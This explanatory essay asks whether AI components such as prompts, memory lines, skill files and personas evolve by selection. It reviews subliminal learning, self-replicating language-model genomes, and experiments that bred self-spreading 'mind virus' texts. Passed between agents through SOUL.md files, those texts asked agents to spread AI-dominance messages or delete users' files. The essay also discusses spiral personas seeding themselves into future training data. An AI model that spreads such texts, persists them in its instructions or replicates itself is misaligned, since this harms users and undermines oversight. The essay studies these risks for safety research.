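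In the original experiments, this worked mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the model as it was before fine-tuning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, cite a proof by Cloud's team that helps to explain the limit. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that turns small changes in weights into changes in the model's output on the number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by Jd. A student that starts from the same base, and takes a small step to reduce its squared error, moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

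d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also assumes that training gave the teacher its trait, but in the procedure above, a prompt did. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait. Across ten traits, pushing a model along such a direction improved its predictions most reliably on text the same model had written.

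Later experiments found that the limit is a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small models and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student had the same base model, and the typical rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for larger models. Training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led another Qwen model to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. Ordinary prose appears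 to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's weights instead of an adapter, and that it usually faded when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues transmitted a trait while adjusting all the weights, so the first finding doesn't hold for every model.

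Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait could pass through more than one generation of models. They gave a model a preference for owls and trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers it generated, then repeated the process with each new model for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. Its students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%, averaged over three such chains. The untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. No weights passed between generations, so the numbers must have carried the preference. A further chain failed at the first step because its teacher answered mostly in words, which the filter removed. The researchers had picked two of the three successful chains because their teachers' answers often passed the filter, so the percentages are probably higher than an average teacher would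 produce.

Subliminal effects don't always need training. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that a bias in one agent could spread along a chain of six agents through ordinary messages that never named it, though the bias weakened along the way.

Whether a trait in training data has its own route depends on how the developer gets the data. When a developer chooses one teacher and trains a student on its output, the trait comes with that teacher, much as it would with a copy of the weights. Collecting text from the public web doesn't involve choosing a particular model, so a trait could get in even if its original host was unpopular. But text from any one model would then be a small part of the mixture, and Vo and colleagues leave open whether a subliminal trait would survive that. Openly stated ideas wouldn't need a related base model to spread. Lopez notes that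 many spiral manifestos were explicitly intended to get into the training data of later models, but offers no evidence that any did.

### How independent each route is

The order below depends on whether anyone has to choose the component's current host and whether a person has to approve each new copy.

| Component, most independent first | What makes a new copy | Who decides | Must someone choose the present host? |
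|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in files that agents share | Software or an agent | The system's designer, in advance, or the agent that reads the line | No |
| The text files that define an agent | The agent, in eggsyntax's proposal | The agent, unless its owner steps in | No |
| Public prompts and skill files | A person or an agent | The person or agent that installs them | No |
| Persona seeds | A person | That person, perhaps at a chatbot's urging | No |
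| Adapters | A person, usually | The person, who also needs a matching model | No |
| Traits in model-written training data | A training run | The developer who picks the data | Usually |
| Merged models, and habits fixed in weights | A person, usually | The person who picks the model or its parents | Yes |

Traits in training data are the hardest to place. Nobody has to notice or approve the trait itself, and these traits would belong near the top if developers took most of their text from the open web without filtering it. They would still have few chances to spread, because each chance requires a training run, whereas a shared file can reach a new agent every time one opens it. The second row is uncertain because the case for agents that copy themselves as sets of files still rests on how easy the steps appear to be, although researchers have watched lines of text pass between agents'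 files.

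## Whether the copies vary and pass their variations on

A line in a shared file has about as free a route of transmission as any AI component. But if the software stores the line word for word and shows it unchanged to every agent, the copies are identical, so selection cannot favor one over another. Weight files have the same limitation, because a copied file matches the original byte for byte. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model reproducing by copying its own weights multiplies but cannot evolve.

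Most computer viruses are in the same position, but DNA differs because a few copying errors get through. Boudry and Friederich put the raw error rate at about one in 100,000 bases. Proofreading and repair reduce it to at most one in 10 billion in organisms such as plants and animals. For a genome of a billion base pairs, that is at most one error in every ten copies.

Some malware changes its own code, usually to get past scanners that look for a known pattern. A common method is to encrypt each copy with a new random key. One copy may look harmless to a scanner and spread further, but its own copies will use other keys, so they don't inherit the advantage. Other malware starts from its current version and replaces some instructions with different ones that do the same job. Those changes can build up from copy to copy, but they affect only how the program looks, so selection could improve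 little besides its disguise.

### A model that writes out its own recipe

Hintze built language models that have heredity. Each model writes out a text, which Hintze calls its genome. The genome is used both as the program that builds and trains a new model and as the text that the new model memorizes. When the surrounding software prompts the trained model with "Let there be life!", the model writes the genome out again, one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and the software runs the result as the next program. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed using a description in the same two ways for self-reproducing machines.

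Mutations occur because a language model picks each byte at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, and occasionally picks a wrong one. The software doesn't let a program read its parent's model file, so anything passed between generations has to go through the text.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the simplest genome, 1,791 bytes of code that trains a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed one line for three generations and had each model write 20 offspring. The three models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and the other 17 offspring all failed. One saved its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the software couldn't find it.

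The copies in this line varied, but the variants left no descendants to inherit their changes. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". All 20 of its offspring had the same change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Other language models can write such genomes. Given a description of the software, five of nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced. Two open models with about 30 billion parameters also did so, but none of the smaller models did.

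### How many errors a lineage can survive

Hintze's figures make it possible to estimate how accurate the copying has to be. Suppose a sequence has L sites that matter and each goes wrong with probability u, independently of the others. The chance of an exact copy is then (1 − u)^L. If intact sequences leave σ times as many copies as damaged ones, the intact version persists when

σ(1 − u)^L > 1

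Biologists call the point at which the left-hand side equals 1 the error threshold. To derive it, write Q for (1 − u)^L and let x be the share of intact sequences. Ignoring the rare errors that repair a damaged copy, the share after one round is

x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x)

When x is very small, the denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies the intact share by σQ. If σQ is below 1, the intact version dies out. If it is above 1, the share settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

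In Hintze's first experiment, 43 of the 60 offspring were exact copies, so Q is about 0.72. With L = 1,791, u is about 0.0002, or one wrong byte in roughly 5,000. Every error was lethal, so there were no damaged versions to compete with, and σ is the number of offspring each model writes. A line of these models therefore needs about 1.4 offspring per model, on average, to continue.

At the same error rate, a model with two offspring could maintain a genome of up to about 3,700 bytes, and one with 20 offspring up to about 16,000. These lengths are rough because the errors aren't independent (the slip that produced "ox.tering" changed four bytes in a row) and because a model may memorise a longer text less well.

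Short texts can tolerate far more errors. If each copy of a 100-character memory line produces two new copies, the line persists until about one character in 145 is copied incorrectly, even if every character matters. Most characters in ordinary prose don't matter, so the real limit on the error rate is even higher.

### What selection does to copying

To test selection, Hintze built a deliberately poor copier, with only about 5.5% of its offspring exact. It had 48 lines that controlled settings such as the model's size and how fast it learned. Damage to one of these lines shifted a setting slightly without crashing the program. Hintze gave each of 100 models the same amount of compute, so a model that needed less compute to train could write more offspring. The original wrote 24, of which about 1.3 would be exact on average, so it was only just above the error threshold.

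The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. After 16 generations, however, 92% of the copies were exact. Two mutations caused this improvement. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two of the settings lines. One made the model larger and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had both mutations.

So selection made the copying more accurate, which reduced the supply of variation. This is a general tendency. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a variant that copies itself more exactly tends to leave more working descendants. In organisms, chance and the time and energy that accurate copying takes keep the mutation rate above zero, but a program can switch mutation off altogether.

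Hintze saw that happen when the weights served as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weight file and altered a few weights at random. The program also contained a table of moves for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and models with better tables left more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most died out because damage built up faster than selection could remove it. Twelve others stopped varying because their models had come to write a comment sign in the middle of the line that altered the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of that line and made exact copies. The remaining populations improved, on average, from handling 50% of blocks correctly to only 57% to 60%, and then stopped improving.

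Hintze tried to prevent freezing by not letting exact copies reproduce, and all 80 populations in that test died out. The basic difficulty was that the same random changes affected both the table of moves and the copying program, and most of them broke the program.

Even with accurate copying, a lineage loses whatever selection doesn't maintain. Hintze put a short story into the comments of one genome and selected only for copying that was accurate and used few resources. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and many of its letters, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, which reduced the resources needed for every later copy. Another genome held 100 facts that its model could recite. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had changed and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. A harmful instruction that didn't help a component spread would presumably decay in the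 same way, unless the copying was close to perfect.

These models had learned almost nothing apart from their own genomes. To see whether a more capable model could reproduce, Hintze took Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ready-made language models, and trained it to write out a genome. The program in the genome had the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a new model from scratch on that text. After the child had trained on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of the genomes it wrote would work. But on seven standard tests, the child's lead over random guessing was only about a third of its parent's.

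Training that one child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip and cost $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. A population of 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on the consumer card. A large company could easily pay for that, so the cost mainly rules out amateurs and escaped models with little money. The loss of knowledge is harder to overcome, since Hintze's projections suggest that a child would still fall well short of its parent after training on 50 times as much text.

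### When models retell a text

When an agent instead passes on a message in its own words, the copies vary a lot, but the next agent may not preserve the variations. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) studied this with chains of language models. Each model received the previous one's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The experiment covered six models and 20 human-written texts, with 50 steps in each chain. At every step the researchers measured the text's toxicity (how rude it was), positivity, difficulty and length.

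They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

Texts that start out different stay different if s is near 1, but all end up near the same value if s is near 0. That value, the attractor, is I/(1 − s), and the strength of its pull is 1 − s. Biologists estimate heritability similarly, from the slope of a line relating offspring to parents, so a strong attractor amounts to low heritability.

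Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing, but rephrasing left the spread of positive and negative texts largely unchanged. An agent that tries to preserve a message's meaning should therefore pass on much more of it than one that uses it as a starting point. The exact instruction also matters. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) notes that researchers who tell models to relay a text "as accurately as possible" may make retelling look more faithful than it otherwise would. The models in the telephone experiment are also old, and newer ones may copy more reliably.

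A moderate pull doesn't stop selection from working, but it does limit how far selection can go. Let z be a trait's average distance from the attractor. Suppose that selection adds S to it in each round, and that retelling then preserves a fraction h of the total:

z′ = h(z + S), which settles at z = hS/(1 − h)

With h = 0.9, selection can hold the trait at a distance of 9S, or nine rounds' worth of progress. With h = 0.1, selection can hold it at only about S/9. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. After the first step, the preference shrank by roughly a tenth per generation, so its h was about 0.9. Without selection, a trait with that h would lose 99.5% of its initial distance in 50 steps, even though each step preserves most of what remains.

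Wording seems especially hard to pass on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The results soon alternated between two similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models. Different models apparently favour much the same phrasing. A memory line that succeeded because of one unusual phrase would probably lose that phrase after a few paraphrases.

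Whether a message has heredity can also depend on which part of it is tracked. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, use the example of Cinderella. People who retell the story nearly always preserve the plot but seldom repeat the sentences, so selection could act on plots even if it could not act on phrasing. Models also sometimes copy a text exactly. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a preliminary run with a chain of 50 agents in which a story passed along unchanged for stretches and was altered in between.

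An attractor can also make copying look more accurate than it is. If every model tends to produce the same text, the copies will match even if none of them took anything from the one before. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that culture can arise and persist this way without copying. One way to check for heredity is to change a copy and see whether its descendants keep the change. If they go back to the original wording, the stability comes from the models and the text has inherited very little. Hintze's "evs." passed this test, because all 20 offspring repeated the mistake. The same check would help with spiral personas, whose resemblance could come from a shared model.

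### When there are several attractors

Differences can persist if a process has more than one attractor. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected a model that draws pictures to a model that describes them. Each description became the prompt for the next picture. They ran 700 such loops from varied starting prompts, and after 100 rounds the results fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. In longer runs, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, a loop sometimes stayed with one motif for several hundred rounds before suddenly switching to another.

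In such a loop, a motif behaves rather like a gene. It passes reliably from one picture to the next, and a sudden switch to another motif acts as a mutation. If people shared pictures of lighthouses more often than pictures of cathedrals, lighthouses could become more common through selection. But selection could only find the best of 12 motifs. A text of 1,791 bytes has an enormous number of possible variants, so selection can in principle keep improving it.

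The anthropologist Dan Sperber claimed that strong attractors swamp selection in human culture. Henrich and Boyd (2002) responded with a model in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, which Acerbi and Mesoudi explain using beliefs about the moon. Some people think the moon is a big rock and others think it has intentions, while beliefs in between tend to slide towards one of the two. If people are slightly more likely to learn from those who think it is a rock, that belief takes over completely in the model, even if the pull towards the other is much stronger. This happens because strong attractors turn a continuous range of beliefs into two distinct types, and selection then determines which type spreads.

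Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this holds only if beliefs never escape from an attractor. A short calculation supports them. Suppose type A leaves 10% more copies than type B. If retelling never turns one type into the other, A takes over. If 1% of retellings switch type, in either direction, A settles at about 90% of the population. If 30% switch, A settles at only about 52%, so its advantage hardly matters.

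They also considered what happens if selection favours a belief that lies between the attractors. The population then ends up at whichever attractor pulls on that belief, rather than staying at the belief itself. For AI components, this means a harmful version of a text can persist only if models tend to reproduce it. Otherwise, retelling will keep changing it into something else, even if it spreads well.

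### What fine-tuned models inherit

Developers often fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on new data. The new model starts with all of its parent's weights, so it should inherit a great deal. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, and traced which had come from which. They compared the models' descriptions, which list features such as licence, languages and intended task.

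Models in the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation alone would produce the reverse. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a trait by the same amount d in every child and adds a random change with variance v. The average squared difference is then d² + v between parent and child, and 2v between siblings. Siblings are therefore more like each other than like the parent when d² is greater than v, or when the shared shift is larger than the typical random change.

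Many of the changes went in the same direction. A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some may have broken the terms of the original licence. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only English, and the documentation became about half as long.

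Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits explain these trends. If so, people who retrain and relabel models act much like an attractor, since they push different models in the same direction. The study can't show how well behaviour passes from parent to child, because a licence is a label that someone types in and doesn't record what the weights do. A behaviour encoded in the weights could survive fine-tuning even if every label changed.

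### Variation that people and models add on purpose

Variation can be deliberate as well as accidental. In the Price equation, a deliberate change counts in the same way as a copying error, as long as later copies inherit it. A person can edit a prompt before posting it, and an agent can improve a skill file before sharing it. Exact copying then becomes an advantage, because every later copy will contain the edit.

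Deliberate changes affect how much of the result is due to selection. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to change more through large, planned changes than through small, random ones. If everyone who copies a prompt makes the same improvement, the improved version will become common even if all versions are copied equally often, because the change happens during copying. Researchers in cultural evolution call this guided variation. Selection, by contrast, needs different versions to exist side by side, and it slows down as they become more alike.

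Language models can also supply variation, but the amount depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to make small changes to a short program, in chains of 300 successive changes. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. They counted the different program structures in each chain, ignoring details such as whether a robot turned left or right. Fewer than 20 structures appeared in 87% of 150 chains with one Gemini model. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program produced about 143 structures per chain.

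Small differences in the prompt had large effects. When the researchers asked for "a small mutation", the chains averaged 1.7 structures, and when they asked for "exploratory modifications", the average was 140. Across seven models, the number of structures ranged from one with Claude Sonnet 4 to 225 with a version of GPT-5 Mini that reasons before it answers. Some models can clearly produce a steady supply of new forms, but the ranking of models is uncertain because these comparisons used only one chain for each model and prompt. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection could move the less inventive models away from their usual patterns.

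Aiming the changes at the right part of the genome also helps. In another of Hintze's experiments, the genome included the table of moves for the block-catching game, written as a string of 64 letters, and code that trained each model to be unsure about those letters. Offspring differed from their parent in about four of the 64 letters, while about 16 in 20 offspring were identical to it everywhere else. Hintze selected the offspring with the best scores and obtained a perfect table in 107 steps. The populations that mutated all their weights never came close to a perfect table.

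Of the components that can spread separately, skill files and prompts come closest to this arrangement. People and agents usually copy them exactly but sometimes edit them and can share the edited version, so later copies can inherit a useful or harmful change intact. Adapters can also pass on changes if someone trains them further and publishes the result. A memory line has this kind of heredity if agents copy it word for word and only occasionally change it, but much less if each agent rewrites it. Heredity is probably weakest for a persona that has no file or prompt of its own, because each new model has to reconstruct it from examples.

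## Whether some variants spread better because of what they are

Accurate copying with occasional edits produces variants of a skill file that selection can act on, but one variant replaces another only if it leaves more copies. This counts as selection only if the variant would also leave more copies on average when both had the same kind of hosts and the same opportunities. The number of copies each variant actually left is often only weak evidence of that average.

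### Becoming common without being better

Luck can make a variant common, especially in a small population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how large this effect can be. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic question. They lost money for wrong answers in one market and paid for every token of output in another. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared, and a language model made each replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and rewrote the prompts of others picked at random. The results are averages over ten runs.

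| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts (of 20) with descendants at the end | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Output costs money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

No prompt had an advantage in the neutral condition, yet two thirds of the founding lineages died out and the largest made up about a third of the population by the end. Someone who saw only that outcome might well look for a feature of the most common prompt that made it spread better.

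The neutral condition also shows why a trend isn't proof of selection. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points there even though nothing rewarded it. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, or the rewriting model may have tended to make prompts more elaborate, which would make the answers longer and more accurate. So of the 57-point rise in the first market, only the 27 points by which that market finished ahead of the neutral condition are clearly due to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the longer answers in the first market, which didn't differ reliably from the neutral ones.

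A variant can also owe its numbers to a busy source. Suppose a source posts B copies of a text, and each copy leads to R further copies on average, each of which leads to R more. R is the reproduction number, the average number of new hosts that one carrier passes a component to. If R is below 1, the total is

B(1 + R + R² + …) = B/(1 − R)

A thousand copies could therefore come from 1,000 posts with R = 0, or from 100 posts with R = 0.9. In both cases, copying dies out after the source stops posting. The number of copies can keep growing without the source only if R is above 1.

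Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading texts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts dating up to 18 March 2026. About 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, tried to start something self-spreading. Nearly every cluster of similar posts came mostly from one agent or a few, rather than from successful spread. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at the same steady rate. Some other agents reposted the message as the posts asked, but they stopped soon after the seven did, and the message apparently never spread from them to further agents. One other text kept appearing for a short time after its main poster stopped, but it was also popular with people, who may have been passing it on.

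Many systems can also produce the same output without copying each other. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced popular themes on Moltbook to their earliest posts. Agents had repeated one phrase because it appeared in the site's skill file, which suggested things to post. The phrase became much rarer when a restart of the site interrupted those suggestions.

Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the successful texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred, and in 96% of the texts that the same language model wrote before any selection. Talk of a coming "convergence" fell from 50% of the unselected texts to 14% of the selected ones. However, some texts, especially the harmful ones, spread less well when they were rewritten without such themes. A feature can therefore help a text spread and still be common mainly because the model tends to produce it.

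### Why selection has to repeat

Suppose a prompt would spread far better with three changes, and each change occurs in one copy out of 1,000. All three will occur together in only one copy out of a billion. But if each change helps a little by itself, selection can make the first one common. The second will then turn up in about one in 1,000 of the copies that already have the first. Accumulating all three this way takes a few thousand copies, plus those needed for each change to become common.

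The saving depends on descent, because the second change has to occur in a copy that inherited the first. If a thousand agents each write a note from scratch every day, some notes will work better than others, but the next day's notes will be no better on average.

A better variant also takes time to become common. In the simple model of selection, the ratio between the numbers of two variants is multiplied by W_A/W_B each round. A variant that starts as one copy in 1,000 and leaves 10% more copies than its rivals needs about 72 rounds to reach half the population. If it leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, it needs ten.

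### What the mind-virus experiments measured

*Mind Viruses* is the most detailed evidence that texts differ in how well they spread among agents. In the first of Papadopoulos and colleagues' two set-ups, six coding agents shared a software project and had 30 turns each. One agent carried a message in its system prompt and could only write to other agents. In one network layout it could write to all five, and in the other to only one, which could then write to the rest.

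At the end, the software warned the other agents that it was about to wipe their context (everything they had read and written in the session) and gave them a last chance to save notes. A language model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for how far the agent had adopted the message's cause. Only a 3 counted as an infection. For the whale message, an agent that merely retold what it had heard got a 1, while a 3 required it to act on the cause or develop its own arguments. An agent that retells a message without believing it may still pass it on, so this strict test of conviction is a poor measure of transmission.

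The message about AI dominance infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign messages spread on nearly all the models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers bred the harmful messages only on Gemini. But they did so because every attempt on Haiku had failed, so Haiku's resistance was probably real.

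Few messages did well in the second layout, where they had to pass through one agent to reach the others. The researchers had selected them in the first layout, where the original carrier could try to persuade every agent directly for 30 turns. A message could score well there if the first carrier was persuasive, even if none of the agents it persuaded then persuaded anyone else, and that kind of success doesn't accumulate over generations.

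The second set-up, a chain of agents, tests transmission more directly. A carrier meets a new agent, and each has ten turns to talk or do something else. The software then wipes both agents' context, so the text survives only in files. If a language model judges that the new agent's files contain the text and would lead that agent to spread it, the agent becomes a carrier in the next round, or "hop". Each hop has a fixed number of meetings, divided equally among the carriers, so the fraction that end in infection estimates the chance of transmission, p. If each carrier meets c new agents, it infects R = pc of them on average, and the text spreads when c is greater than 1/p.

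The researchers ran this test with four texts containing requests to agents, from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. The infection rate depended heavily on where an agent saved the text. In 88% of carriers, the text was in SOUL.md, which becomes part of the system prompt, and 55% of these carriers' meetings led to an infection. When the text was only in other files, 17% of meetings did, mostly because the carrier never brought it up. A copy in SOUL.md therefore takes about two meetings to produce one new infection, compared with about six for a copy elsewhere.

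The chance of infection also depended on the host:

- *Model.* Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the message about AI dominance, was about as susceptible to these texts as Haiku. A model's general ability was therefore a poor guide to its resistance.
- *Situation.* Agents with nothing to do caught the texts more easily than agents with a task. Busy carriers often got distracted and forgot to pass the text on. Agents were also more wary if they thought they were talking over a social network.
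- *Warning.* One paragraph in SOUL.md told agents that some ideas try to spread themselves and that they shouldn't comply with requests to pass such things on. It stopped all four texts. The researchers then tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning on Haiku, and after 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had got past the first new agent.

These differences between hosts make it harder to compare texts outside the laboratory. A text that happened to start among idle Gemini agents would leave many more copies than an equally good text that started among Sonnet agents.

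The researchers scored the candidate texts and chose which to keep, and the language model that wrote the next versions could see the scores. The experiments therefore show that texts differ in how well they spread and that a deliberate search can find texts that spread well, but not that selection would begin without such a search.

A further experiment comes closer to answering this question. The researchers ran each of the four finished texts through 20 hops without a model to improve it. Agents usually copied the text exactly but sometimes edited it. For two of the texts, edited versions soon died out and most of the survivors were identical to the original, while edits accumulated in the other two. The researchers then gave each surviving version 50 new meetings and found that some edited versions of the latter two texts infected more agents than the original.

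Here, nobody asked for the edits or selected them for quality. But the software arranged every meeting, the judge decided which agents could continue as carriers, and the researchers erased all files except SOUL.md between hops, which forced the text to pass through the file where it spreads best. Chance could also have had a large effect, because with 20 meetings per hop and a success rate of around half, only about ten carriers remained each time. In a test with 50 meetings, two versions that both succeed about half the time have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The result justifies repeating the experiment with many more agents.

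The researchers ran a more realistic test on a private copy of Moltbook, where a text had to pass from a post into an agent's files and then into a new post. After extensive searching, they found no post that could get through a second round by persuasion alone. Other posts on the site diluted the message, and the agents' own versions of it were too vague to infect other agents.

### What the parasite analogy predicts

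Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asked what should happen if spiral personas behave like parasites. The post starts from the premise that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern that produces it harms people, so the persona's apparent kindness doesn't show how dangerous the pattern is.

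In biology, the way a parasite spreads affects how much it can harm its host and still spread. Douglas applies this idea to four routes. A persona in a long private relationship depends on its user coming back, so selection should keep it fairly mild. A pattern that spreads when users post about it depends on them functioning only long enough to post, and dramatic behaviour might even attract attention. If the pattern spreads through the training data of future models, the user's condition after uploading the text doesn't affect its spread. If AI systems pass the pattern directly to each other, nothing about the route limits the harm to people.

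Douglas doubts that one pattern could be good at all of these, and so predicts that distinct strains will develop. They would differ in whether they maintain long relationships or burn out quickly, whether they suit Reddit or Discord, and what kinds of people they attract. Writing in February 2026, Douglas expected these differences to show within a year or so. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. If the same persona often used several routes, that would count against the whole parasite analogy.

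The post makes three more predictions. Features that help with transmission, such as arguing for AI rights, should become universal, while decorative ones such as spirals should drift. Attempts to suppress the personas should lead within months to versions that are harder to detect. There should be many mild cases of harm, some severe ones and fewer in between.

The predictions are useful because they could fail, but the first two need to be more precise before anyone can test them fairly. One is that personas will diverge and the other is that they will converge. Both can be true of different features, so an observer has to decide in advance which features count as functional and which as decoration. Douglas admits that spirals themselves may turn out to be functional.

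### Whether distinct strains appeared

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the prediction. A test would require sorting personas by route and comparing early cases with late ones. The few general descriptions published so far mostly suggest uniformity.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that communities interested in AI sentience have converged on the same themes, including recursion, awakening and hidden patterns, and the same images, such as mirrors and portals. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and notes that similar language appeared in unrelated accounts and in models from different companies. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement, which suggests that most posts led to few or no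 new cases.

This uniformity counts mildly against strong selection, but it is mainly in imagery. Douglas predicted differences in function, which these descriptions don't measure. Some of the material also dates from 2025, before the prediction.

A year may also be too short for weaker selection to show. Douglas suggests that a generation might last between days and weeks. At one generation a week, a variant that starts as one copy in 1,000 and leaves 10% more copies than the rest would make up about 12% of the population after a year. At one generation every three weeks, it would reach only about 0.5%. So even a careful survey that found no strains would be evidence against large advantages but not small ones. Douglas makes a similar point, and adds that if the strains don't appear because the phenomenon stayed small, the parasite analogy will still have been of little use for predicting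 events.

### The objection that personas are a by-product of training

One commenter under the post raised a more basic objection, that the personas don't evolve by natural selection at all. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text well or earns high ratings, and everything the model later does in conversation follows from that. The commenter wrote that "its ALL spandrels", meaning features that exist only as side effects of something else. The only step in this process that might count as reproduction is copying the weight file, and those copies contain no errors for selection to work on.

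Another commenter compared the model to a man with a talent for vaguely spiritual talk, who finds that people like it and learns to steer conversations that way. On this view, the messages for other AIs are superficial. The commenter thought the best evidence for this was that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

The objection is largely right about weights. Copies of a weight file are identical, so a persona that exists only as a tendency in the weights has no variants to compete with.

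Training on text written by models creates a loop from weights to text and back to weights. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) put models with particular personas through repeated cycles of this loop. Given an opening on an everyday subject, a small Qwen model trained on data from one persona wrote a spiral manifesto that asked readers to share it. A text that asks people to copy it can evidently come straight from the weights, so two similar seeds online needn't have a common ancestor. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further, so the extra cycles seem to have added little in most cases. Selection through this loop would require some versions of the trait to get into more training runs than rival versions, which nobody has shown.

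The objection fails in principle for circulating text. An agent that saves a message to its files and later sends it to another agent completes a reproductive loop, and the 20-hop experiment shows that agents change the text and pass their changes on. People who repost and edit seeds form another. But the objection may still be correct about most of what has happened so far. On Moltbook the loop seems to have broken after one step, and in the experiment the researchers had to arrange every meeting to get it to run for 20.

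The end of GPT-4o doesn't settle whether the personas were a by-product of that model or parasites that depended on it, because new cases should have become rare either way. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* attributes the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it daily, according to Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model That Some Users Literally Fell in Love With*. Evidence from before the withdrawal could help distinguish the two explanations, since selection should have made seeds that still worked on newer models more common while 4o was declining. But the commenter gave no counts, and OpenAI had also trained its later models against the personas, which either explanation would have to take into account.

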